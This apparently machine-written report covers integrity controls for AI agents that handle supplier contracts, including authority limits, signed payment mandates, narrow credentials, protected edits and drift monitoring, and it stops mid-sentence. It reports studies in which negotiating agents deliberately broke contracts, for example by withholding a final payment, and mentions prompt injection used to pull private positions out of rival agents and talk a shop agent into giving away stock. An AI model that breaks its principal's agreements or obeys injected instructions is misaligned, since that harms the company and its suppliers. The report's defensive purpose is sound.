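# Data-integrity controls for AI agents that act on contracts, and how drift in their behaviour is detected

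## What these agents do and how contract records go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Companies now use agents to extract dates and prices from signed contracts, draft agreements, negotiate with suppliers and, in some cases, commit the company to the negotiated terms. When no person performs each step, the company depends on its contract records being correct and on the agent continuing to behave as it did when the company decided to trust it. Data-integrity controls protect the records, and monitoring helps detect drift, a systematic change in an agent's behaviour over time.

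### Agents, tool calls and contract work

A language model on its own only produces text. According to *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in legal practice, an agent adds planning, which splits a long job into smaller ones; memory, which carries facts from one step to the next; and tools, which connect the model to databases and other software.

The model uses a tool by issuing a tool call, a structured request for software to do something. *FABRIC* (Verma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a method for generating training data for agents, specifies each tool by its name, its arguments and their types, which arguments are required, and its output. A call to change a price might consist of the name `set_unit_price`, a contract number and the figure 10.30. The software runs the call and returns a result, which the model reads before choosing its next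 step. The format does very little to ensure that the values are correct. A call with 13.00 instead of 10.30 has the same name and argument types, and the software returns the same confirmation unless someone has built a further check.

Many tool calls only look something up, such as a contract's notice clause. A binding action is a tool call that changes the rights, duties or money of the principal (the person or company the agent acts for), such as sending a notice under that clause. How far the notice legally binds the principal depends on the authority the principal gave the agent or appeared to give it.

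The fullest public account of a deployed contract agent describes one that reads contracts. OpenAI built it for its own finance department after the monthly load grew from hundreds of contracts to more than a thousand in under six months, while the team gained only one person (OpenAI, 2025). The agent takes in PDFs, scans and phone photos of pages with handwritten edits. It retrieves the passages relevant to a given term, without loading the whole file, and turns them into structured data such as start dates, billing terms and renewal clauses. If a term is non-standard, the agent adds its reasoning and a reference. Finance staff check the output the next morning. This workflow does not commit anyone to anything, but other finance work uses the resulting table, so a wrong renewal date that the reviewer misses can cause errors there later. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it was handling five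 times as many contracts with a team of the same size (OpenAI, 2026). It was also building a procurement agent with the accounting firm PwC, and the two companies listed payments among the areas for further agents.

Agents that negotiate come closer to binding action. Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum on its "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases that buyers have no time to negotiate individually. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites Pactum for the claim that these agents reach thousands of suppliers. According to Procurement Magazine (2026), they negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Pactum also reports more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), Maersk and Vodafone also use AI negotiators at scale, and the terms are binding.

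Much of this rests on sellers' claims about their own products. Liu and colleagues relied on press releases and vendor pages for the commercial part of their survey and warn that they could not verify the claims. Walmart has been more guarded than its vendor. In a statement about its agents in general, Walmart (2025) was still weighing which actions are suitable for agents to take on their own and where human approval remains essential.

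Liu and colleagues list drafting systems that divide a transactional document among a drafting agent, a validating agent and a compliance agent. PYMNTS's *Docusign’s AI Reads Signed Contracts to Find Missed Savings* (2026) describes software that reads signed supplier agreements and flags discounts, credits and renewals that a company might otherwise miss. A person still decides what to do about a flagged renewal. An agent that also sends the notice, adjusts the price and releases the payment needs many more controls.

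The word "contract" has two technical senses unrelated to supplier agreements. On a blockchain, a "smart contract" is a program that the network stores and runs when its conditions are met. In software engineering, a contract is a specification of what a piece of code requires of its input and guarantees about its output. The tool descriptions of Verma and colleagues come close to that sense. The senses are sometimes mixed, as in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which covers both the review of loan documents and a system that uses smart contracts to detect health insurance fraud. Some papers on document editing also call a specification an "edit contract", though "edit specification" is less likely to be misread. In this report, "contract" on its own has its legal meaning, an agreement between parties.

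### The supplier example

A hypothetical purchasing agent manages 1,200 supplier contracts and takes 40 binding actions a day. It may commit up to 50,000 euros per supplier per month, or a theoretical maximum of 60 million euros a month across all suppliers. Staff later correct 2% of its actions, or about four in a five-day week.

One of the agreements, contract 117, has a unit price of 10.00 euros. The supplier may raise the price once a year in line with an index, by at most 3%, so the next price is at most 10.30 euros. The contract expires on 31 March 2027. A party that does not want it to renew must give notice at least 60 days before then, by 30 January 2027. That day is a Saturday, so an agent that sends notices only on working days has to act by Friday the 29th.

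Suppose the database entry for contract 117 gives the notice period as 30 days, but the contract requires a longer one. The agent will calculate a deadline of 1 March, send a well-written notice in February, and get no error message, but the notice will be weeks late. A record that a call leaves wrong without raising an error is a silent wrong state. This is the characteristic problem with this kind of work, and the mistake stays in the data until a date or an invoice reveals it.

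### Data integrity and the Clark-Wilson model

Contract records went wrong long before agents used them. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a car maker that gave a language model the data from thousands of its supplier contracts and found price reductions that its procurement staff had never followed up. Acting on them saved millions of dollars. The signed contracts were correct, but the company's purchasing had not followed them, so an agent that worked only from past purchases would have kept paying the old prices.

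Data integrity is the property that records are complete, consistent and changed only in authorised ways. People tend to forget completeness. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 employees closed 186 real sales, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking their owners for approval. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Each agent worked from an interview of under ten minutes, which often left out such details, and the owner had no later chance to stop the purchase. Anthropic notes that agents should not be deployed this way in the real world.

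The classic account of integrity in business systems dates from 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared commercial with military security policy. They argued that commerce needs its own kind of model, one that governs how data may change. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* documents a three-day meeting held that October in response to their paper.

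In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change protected data only by running approved procedures, which must take the data from one valid state to another. Separate verification procedures check that the data are valid at a given moment. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data, and refuses everything else. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. Each procedure logs enough for someone to reconstruct what happened. Input from outside is treated as untrusted, and a procedure must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

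The agent fits this scheme better as a user than as an approved procedure, because certifying a procedure means establishing that it produces a valid result for every possible input, and nobody can establish that for a language model. What the agent writes into a tool call is then untrusted input, like an email from a supplier. Those emails also deserve suspicion because they can contain prompt injection, instructions planted in text that another model will read. PYMNTS reports that in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, one successful entrant used prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal their private positions.

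Most controls on contract agents implement part of the 1987 model, with the agent in place of the user.

| Part of the model | In the supplier example | Control that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted combinations of user, procedure and data | The agent may commit 50,000 euros per supplier per month and no more | Limits of authority |
| Approved procedures | A price change to contract 117 leaves every other clause as it was | Protected records, with an edit specification: a machine-checked statement of what one edit may change and what must survive it |
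| Acceptance or rejection of untrusted input | A proposed price of 10.50 fails before it reaches the database | A gate: a check that allows or rejects a tool call before it runs |
| Separation of duties | Someone other than the agent approves an unusual settlement | Review by a person or by a judge, a model that scores an action where no exact rule can decide |
| Verification procedures | The notice period in the database matches the signed text | Comparison of records with the contract, during edits and again in repairs |
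| Log | An auditor can rebuild each change to contract 117 | A log that others can verify |

Contract agents need a way to reverse actions and a way to handle drift, both of which lie largely outside the model. A good log lets staff reconstruct a termination notice in full, but it can't remove the notice from the supplier's inbox. For such cases, an operator needs either a delay before the action or a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the effect of one that can't be erased. Drift is a problem for certification. Certifying a program makes sense because the program stays the same until someone changes it, and that person can have it certified again. An agent's behaviour, however, can shift even when the company's own software and rules stay the same.

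### Five ways things go wrong

All five can happen to contract 117.

1. In a corrupted document, the agent updates the price clause and loses the 3% cap while rewriting the file, a kind of damage that researchers have measured.
2. In a forbidden but accepted change, the agent enters a price of 10.50 euros and the database stores it, because the field takes any number.
3. In a duplicated action, the payment service answers too slowly, and the agent pays the same invoice again.
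4. In a destructive action, the agent deletes the only copy of an amendment, or ends the contract, and no later call can restore what was there.
5. In drift, the agent comes over some months to accept the supplier's first offer at renewal more often than it used to, although its instructions and the market are the same.

A forbidden but accepted change is the easiest of these errors for outsiders to provoke. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom talked an agent running a shop into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

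Agents also accept bad terms without being tricked. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a quantity and a payment, deliberately leaving out the approval rules and cost checks that surround such systems in production. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle class in 0.6% and the flagship models in none. But the prompts gave every model the formula for its own profit. A purchasing agent has no such formula for the cap in contract 117 and has to find the clause that sets it. If an earlier edit dropped that clause, even a flagship model won't flag 10.50 as wrong.

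### Why drift differs from a single error

Staff can trace a single error, such as the price of 10.50, to the call that caused it, restore the right figure and recover the overpayment of 200 euros per 1,000 units. Drift is a change across a series of actions, each of which may be correct. For example, an agent that used to ask for a better price at six renewals in ten may now ask at four in ten. The company then pays more than it used to, even though each renewal is within the agent's authority and would pass any check of that action alone.

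An agent's results vary by chance from day to day, even when nothing about it has changed. An agent that takes 40 actions a day, 2% of which need correction, will average 0.8 corrections a day. If errors fall independently of one another, about 45% of days will bring no corrections, and roughly one day in 22 will bring three or more. Three corrections in one day are therefore weak evidence that the agent has changed. A day without corrections is also weak evidence that it hasn't, because even if the true rate doubled to 4%, one day in five would still bring none. To tell drift from chance, the operator needs a baseline, which is a record of accepted behaviour, and enough later actions to compare with it.

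The correction rate also counts only the errors people notice, and they may miss some that cost them money. In two parallel runs of its marketplace, Anthropic randomly assigned participants' agents to Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents running on Haiku got worse prices. For example, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. This was a small pilot among volunteers from one company, and people may watch a supplier's prices more closely than those of used goods.

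Changing the model is one way drift begins, and the shift can be small. When Liang and Xu replaced GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini on the buyer's side, against the same seller, the buyer's average share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. A purchasing manager reading contracts one at a time would be unlikely to notice that difference.

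## Set the limits of what the agent may agree to

If the purchasing agent orders parts for 60,000 euros from one supplier, 10,000 euros above its monthly limit, the company will probably have to pay for them, even though no employee saw the order. The operator therefore has to decide what the agent may agree to, tell suppliers about the limits that affect them, and make it technically impossible for the agent to exceed its limits.

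### When an automated act binds the company

In the United States, the basic text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer. The Act calls a program that acts without review by an individual an "electronic agent", and its drafters regarded such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters explained in their comments that the intention the law requires comes from programming and using the machine. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience, and left it to the courts to fit those into the definition.

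Under section 15 of the Act, a notice counts as received once it enters the system that the recipient designated or uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if nobody reads it. A company that sends a supplier a notice by mistake therefore can't claim it wasn't received just because the supplier hadn't opened it.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, has no force until a country enacts it. It covers forming, changing, performing and ending contracts. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's action is attributed to. Without one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it, and a surprising result alone does not change that. In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL (2025) separates attribution from liability, which it leaves to other law.

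A company can also owe damages for what its system told someone, even without a contract on those terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal disagreed and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, reasoning that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The decision suggests that a correct policy stored elsewhere is a poor defence.

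### Errors and unexpected outputs

Section 10 of the US Act gives some relief for errors in electronic messages, but little of it helps a company whose own agent made the error. An individual who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the result if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report the error promptly, return or destroy anything received, and not have benefited from it. The rule could help a supplier's clerk who types 1.03 instead of 10.30 into a form run by the purchasing agent. The parties can't exclude this rule by contract, so the agent should ask for confirmation before it accepts a figure from a person.

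If the agent makes the mistake, the company must rely on an error-detection procedure agreed with the other party or on the ordinary law of mistake. Suppose both companies have agreed to compare each order with a second message before acting on it. The purchasing agent sends both messages, but the order arrives as 1,000 units instead of 100, and the supplier skips the comparison that would have exposed the difference. The purchasing company can then avoid the order. States enact the Act as their own statutes, such as the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, so an operator should check the local version.

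UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a party bears the risk of its own system's output. Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

The guide applies this article to programming errors and to interference by third parties, which could include a prompt injection.

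Courts may be less forgiving, as the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange that, because of an oversight, stopped receiving market prices. B2C2, a trading company, had given its program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the exchange had too few orders. In April 2017 the exchange's software bought ether for two customers at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day.

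The majority held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades and that they were not void for mistake. It considered whether B2C2's programmer, between writing the program and the moment of contract, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. The judges found that he had set the price mainly to protect his company. They also noted that the traders had chosen to deal through programs without bargaining for a right to review the results.

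One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, a commentary on the case, he would have let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error. His test may be easier to apply to language models. The majority's test was for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. It depends on what a programmer had in mind, and nobody decides in advance how a language model will answer each offer.

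Newer texts address agents more directly. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms that companies could put into their own agreements, though the institute had not approved the draft of 28 May. A new Commonwealth model law, described in Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, should help member states adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts. None of these has legal effect until a legislature or the parties adopt it.

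### Why an internal limit may not protect the company

The order for 60,000 euros exceeds a limit that exists only in the company's settings. The supplier has no reason to suspect this, so even article 8 would not help the company. Employers already face this problem with human buyers. A buyer who appears to have the authority can bind the employer to an order that goes beyond the buyer's instructions.

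The company's case against a price of 10.50 euros under contract 117 is less clear. The supplier signed the 3% cap, so it knows that the price is too high. But two companies can always agree to change a cap, and the agent's acceptance may look like an ordinary concession. In a country that has enacted article 8, the company would have a much better case against a price of 1,050 euros, about 100 times the permitted price. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, even that case might depend on what the supplier knew.

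The company's framework agreement with each supplier can state what the agent may do, up to what value, and that larger orders have no effect until a named employee confirms them. A supplier that accepts an unconfirmed order for 60,000 euros then does so at its own risk. The company doesn't need to disclose the highest price the agent would accept, and doing so would weaken its bargaining position.

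### Authority in machine-readable form

An instruction to "handle routine purchases" leaves the model to decide what is routine. For software to enforce a limit, the operator has to state it in terms that the software can compare with a tool call. The supplier agent's authority could look like this:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted acts | Order goods; accept an index-linked price change; renew for up to 12 months; send notice of non-renewal; pay an invoice that matches an order and a delivery |
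| Excluded acts | Change any other clause; end a contract early; settle a dispute; withhold a payment that is due; change a supplier's bank details or these limits |
| Value | 50,000 euros per supplier per calendar month, counting the full value of a commitment in the month the agent makes it |
| Price | As each contract allows; for contract 117, at most 10.30 euros at the next increase |
| Counterparty | Suppliers under the 1,200 contracts, identified by supplier number and known bank account |
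| Expiry | 31 December 2026, unless the head of purchasing renews the authority |
| Revocation | The head of purchasing or a deputy, at any time and with immediate effect |

The value limit needs a rule for what to count. Signing a 12-month renewal that requires purchases of at least 5,000 euros a month commits the company to at least 60,000 euros. That is over the limit, but a system that counts only the first month's 5,000 will allow it. The software also needs a running total for each supplier, since a limit on single orders won't stop ten orders of 6,000 euros. The total should not count an order again when the agent pays for it.

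An agent with a value limit still needs a price limit. An order for 4,700 units at 10.50 euros each comes to 49,350 euros, which is within a 50,000-euro value limit, even though the company overpays by 940 euros.

Expiry can also cause losses. If nobody renews the authority after 31 December, the agent can't send the notice for contract 117 that is due by 29 January, and the contract renews. The operator should therefore pair each expiry date with a list of pending deadlines and a person who takes them over. When the company revokes an agent's authority, it needs a similar list of the agent's open offers, because it has to withdraw them as well as block the agent. Otherwise a supplier may still be able to accept one.

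### A signed mandate, step by step

A company can attach the limits to the transaction, so that the other side sees them. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, does this for purchases. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, with support for purchases made while no person is present. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

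AP2 relies on digital signatures. The signer computes a signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the text has changed since. When no person is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", one for the order and one for the payment. They contain constraints, such as a maximum price, and the agent's public key, but don't yet refer to a particular purchase. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
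2. The user reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model involved. An approved agent provider can also sign.
3. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant returns a signed version with the items and prices.
4. The agent signs two "closed mandates" with its own key. Each includes a hash of the merchant's signed order, a short fingerprint that would change if the order did.
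5. The provider of the payment method checks the payment mandate against the user's constraints. If it complies, the provider issues a payment credential for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the order mandate in the same way and compares the hash with its own order. Its payment processor checks that the credential fits the order.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute along with the mandates.

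The checks have to run in deterministic code, even if a participant otherwise uses a language model. A supplier using this scheme would receive the relevant limit with the order, so it could hardly claim it didn't know the limit.

The signatures don't prove that the purchase was a good idea, or even what the user wanted. The agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. If the draft omits the 3% cap and the user doesn't notice, an order at 10.50 euros will pass every check. The signatures also can't show that the employee who signed had the power to bind the company, or that the goods arrived.

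To stop an agent from approving several orders under one open mandate, the AP2 specification forbids it to present another open mandate unless the merchant or payment provider has rejected the previous one. This is a weakness because the rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the party the mandate should restrain. A company with a monthly limit should keep its own running total.

AP2 also covers only purchases and payments. Developers can define new kinds of constraint, but a renewal or a termination notice would need a separate scheme. The current version does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, or set rules for keeping evidence and resolving disputes.

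### Credentials no wider than the authority

A credential is whatever a system accepts as permission to act, such as a password, a key or an access token. If the agent's authority is limited to 50,000 euros but its bank token can transfer any sum to any account, the limit holds only if the model follows its instructions. A prompt injection in a supplier's email could then bypass it. AP2 is designed on the assumption that the agent may itself be an attacker, so the payment credential in step 5 works for only one purchase.

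Security engineers call this principle least privilege. Each user or program gets only the access its task requires. The purchasing agent gets a payment credential that works only for known supplier accounts, and a database account that can change a price but can't delete a contract. The agent also can't have write access to its own limits or to suppliers' bank details. It would have both if it used an administrator's account shared with other software.

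Narrow credentials also reduce the largest possible loss. With one credential for all suppliers, a compromised agent could commit the full 60 million euros a month. If the company issues a separate credential for each job, valid for one supplier and a few hours, the agent can commit at most 50,000 euros during that job.

### Whether agents keep the agreements they make

Limits and credentials can stop an agent from doing too much, but they can't make it do what the company has promised. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tests agents on both making and keeping agreements. In its simulation, a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. Ingredient prices can change, stock can spoil, and deliveries can fall short.

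Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 159 agreements in 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts did not benefit both sides. The models did well when conditions were predictable. In one of the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both parties on average. None of the contracts included a clause covering delivery shortfalls unless the researchers told the models to add one. This is a reason to give the purchasing agent a standard contract that already includes such clauses.

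To test separately whether agents carry out their contracts, the researchers wrote 180 contracts and ran 4,860 games with them. In one group of games, the other party was a conventional program that kept to the contract as long as the agent did. The agents still broke the contract in 16% to 90% of these games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once it had all the goods, and ended up about 6% better off than a program that kept to the contract. Claude Opus 5, as a supplier, broke the contract in 42% of games. In one of them, it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

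The agents broke contracts they had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil about as readily as those with a 55% chance, so difficulty doesn't explain these results. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and Zimmermann classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' breaches as deliberate.

However, the breach rate depends heavily on the prompt. In the main experiment, the prompt told the agents only to maximise their own gain, and the simulation had no courts and no renegotiation. The main penalty for breaking a contract was that the other party stopped cooperating, which no longer mattered to a customer that already had all the goods. When the researchers told the agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same party again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Some of those breaches may have been bad luck, since even the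 program written to comply broke 2.8% of its contracts as a supplier. The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a purchasing agent with sensible instructions. But even a 3% rate would mean 36 broken agreements for a company with 1,200 contracts, which would be a serious problem.

The company would be responsible for those breaches. Under article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, using an automated system does not in itself excuse a party from the consequences of failing to comply with the law. If the supplier also uses an agent, a single missed payment could lead that agent to stop cooperating, as the models in the simulation nearly always did after the other side broke the contract.

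An operator should therefore tell the agent to keep its agreements, but shouldn't depend on the instruction. A check on tool calls can't catch a payment that the agent never makes. The company needs a list, drawn from the signed text, of what it owes under each contract and when. It also needs ordinary software that compares the list with what has happened. For contract 117, that software can pay each approved invoice on its due date. The agent can ask an employee to stop a payment if it has a reason to withhold the money.

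## Protect the contract text and data while the agent edits them

An agent authorized to change the price in contract 117 can still accidentally delete the 3% cap while rewriting the file. Value limits and narrow credentials would not prevent this, so the operator also needs controls on the edit.

### How much damage repeated editing does

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits by a language model. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 working environments across 52 professional domains, from accounting to music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the tasks don't require.

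Checking a complex edit normally takes a person or a reference answer. The test needs neither because its edits can be reversed. In one task, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model then merges the files in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. Software breaks both versions into parts and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. In a recipe, for example, writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

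| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. These losses include altered content as well as deleted content. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice. A reviewer might miss a cap changed from 3% to 8% because the clause is still there and reads normally.

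Most of the damage also came from large drops. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and many others were nearly perfect. GPT-5.4 had at least one such drop in 55% of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. A short trial can therefore mislead an operator. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but ended at 48.3 and 64.1.

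Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its score on the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Scores also varied with format. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models made essentially no errors, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 domains. Reorganising a whole document was harder than making local changes.

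Giving four of the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered their scores by another 6 points on average. In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban explained that models can't reliably write programs on the spot for so many formats, so they go back to reading and rewriting entire files. Programmers who discussed the study online objected that coding agents usually find one passage and replace only that, and the test setup had no dedicated command for this. The comparison is therefore good evidence against general-purpose file tools but provides little evidence about targeted edits.

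Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test and its tool setup as simplified. Production systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. The study also had no human comparison. A purchasing agent will rarely reorganise one contract 20 times, and a price change is a local edit, but many supply contracts are longer than the documents in the main test.

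An operator can run the same kind of test on its own contracts. According to Laban, this takes a set of reversible tasks, a program that breaks a document into its parts, and a rule for comparing two versions. For contract 117, the agent could split the price schedule by product group and then merge it back together. The program would compare every price, date and clause with the original.

### Newer systems and office files

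Newer models have replaced those in the study. Laban expects models to reach top scores on DELEGATE-52 soon, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. Newer systems still cause damage in tests on related tasks. In *AVCodeEdit* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and two other recent models edited audio-video projects over three rounds, with one new goal in each. Of the checks on material that should stay unchanged, 88% to 92% of those that passed initially still passed by the third round.

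Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, gave three commercial agents 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. An agent could fail by changing too little, such as correcting a figure but not the chart based on it, or by changing too much. OpenAI's Codex, which is labelled gpt-6-sol in the records, made the requested edit in all 50 simple tasks but passed only 42, because in the other eight a hidden worksheet had become visible. No agent passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, which each involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document.

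That zero should be read with some caution, because a task counted as failed if any one check failed, and no human reviewed whether the results were usable. In one error relevant to contracts, an agent changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice. A purchasing company that signed the new wording could owe money before it received a compliant invoice.

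Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DocOps*, looked more closely at how such failures happen. They wrote 210 tasks for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex with written guidance on file formats, passed 67.1%. A human reviewer agreed with the automatic verdict in 122 of 128 sampled cases. The researchers identified three types of failure:

- **Losing track of the document.** The agent makes each local edit but leaves pages in the wrong order, or loses a hidden sheet.
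- **Checking only the surface.** The agent accepts a result that looks right, such as a cell with a plausible number where the task required a formula. This was the most common type.
- **Destructive editing.** The agent breaks formulas, tables, styles or bookmarks while making the requested change.

All three could affect a contract file. An agent might update the price in the main text but leave the old price in an annex, then check only the main text. Or it might turn a live cross-reference to the cap clause into plain text, so the reference points to the wrong clause after the next renumbering.

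### Exact values and expiry times

Agents also handle values that other systems give them and expect back unchanged. A supplier's ordering system might issue a quote reference that is valid for 15 minutes. If the agent changes one character of the reference or waits too long, the order fails.

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks of this kind. It calls such a value an "observation contract", a term unrelated to legal contracts. A simulated clock controlled the expiry times, and software compared hashes to check that values stayed identical. Each model attempted every task three times. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 attempts.

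Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5 succeeded in 71% of attempts, GPT-5.1 in 48% and GPT-5.2 in 75%. According to Wang and colleagues, these models share the same base and differ only in later training. An operator that updates the model should therefore repeat this kind of test, even if the new version does better on general benchmarks.

GPT-5.1 also retried 42 failed attempts. It succeeded in six with no hint, and in eight when told what type of error it had made. The paper describes this as a useful training signal, but a difference of two attempts is weak evidence. For expiry times, the paper recommends software that reads and enforces the limits. Software can also protect exact values by keeping the full quote reference and giving the agent a short name such as `quote_A`. When the agent uses the name, the software inserts the exact reference, or rejects the call if the quote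 has expired. Suppliers' bank account numbers need the same treatment, since a model should never have to retype them.

### Store the terms as fields

The most effective way to prevent rewriting errors is not to have the model reproduce the text. The company can store each contract's price, cap, expiry date and notice period as separate database fields, which its other software uses as the authoritative copy. The signed document stays read-only as the legal evidence of what the parties agreed, and each field refers to the clause it came from. The company adds any amendment to the file as a new document.

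Values that depend on other values should be stored as formulas. For contract 117, the software calculates the highest next price from the current price and the cap, and the last day for notice from the expiry date and the notice period. In one of the tasks set by Wu and Wu, an agent reportedly replaced an average formula with the correct current figure, a problem nobody would notice until the underlying data changed. Similarly, a notice deadline stored as a fixed date would stay the same even after the parties agreed on a longer notice period.

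Using fields doesn't correct mistakes made when someone first filled them in, such as entering a notice period of 30 days instead of 60. Someone has to compare the fields with the signed text before the company relies on them.

### Limit each edit and check it before saving

When the agent still has to edit text, such as when drafting an amendment, it should submit only the passage it is changing. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) uses this method for draft radiology reports. Each sentence has a fixed identifier, and the model can only replace a sentence or insert a new one after it. The model returns a short list of changes, each with a reference to the supporting evidence. Software checks the list and applies it to the original, so all other sentences stay the same. Malformed responses made another attempt necessary in 82 cases with Claude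 Opus 5.5 and in none with GPT-6.1 Sol.

The list of permitted operations has to cover the edits the work requires. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) tested a system that lets a model replace up to 40 consecutive lines of a scientific article. In the main comparison, this method preserved an unrelated sentence in all 192 cases, while rewriting the whole section preserved it in none, but a script had been set up to produce that difference. In a more informative run with a live model, Qwen3.7-plus, the system accepted 144 of 192 edits. The other 48 failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format did not allow. Eight of the accepted edits did not preserve the unrelated sentence.

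When an edit fails, Yang's system goes back to rewriting the whole section. A contract system should stop instead, because rewriting would bring back the original risk.

Tools can also be too restrictive for the model to do its job. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed only 13.8% of tasks with a fixed set of document commands, compared with 67.1% in Codex, where it could write its own programs. The fixed commands had to serve many different tasks, whereas a command for one recurring job, such as recording an index-linked price change, is easier to get right.

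Three further checks limit the damage from a text edit:

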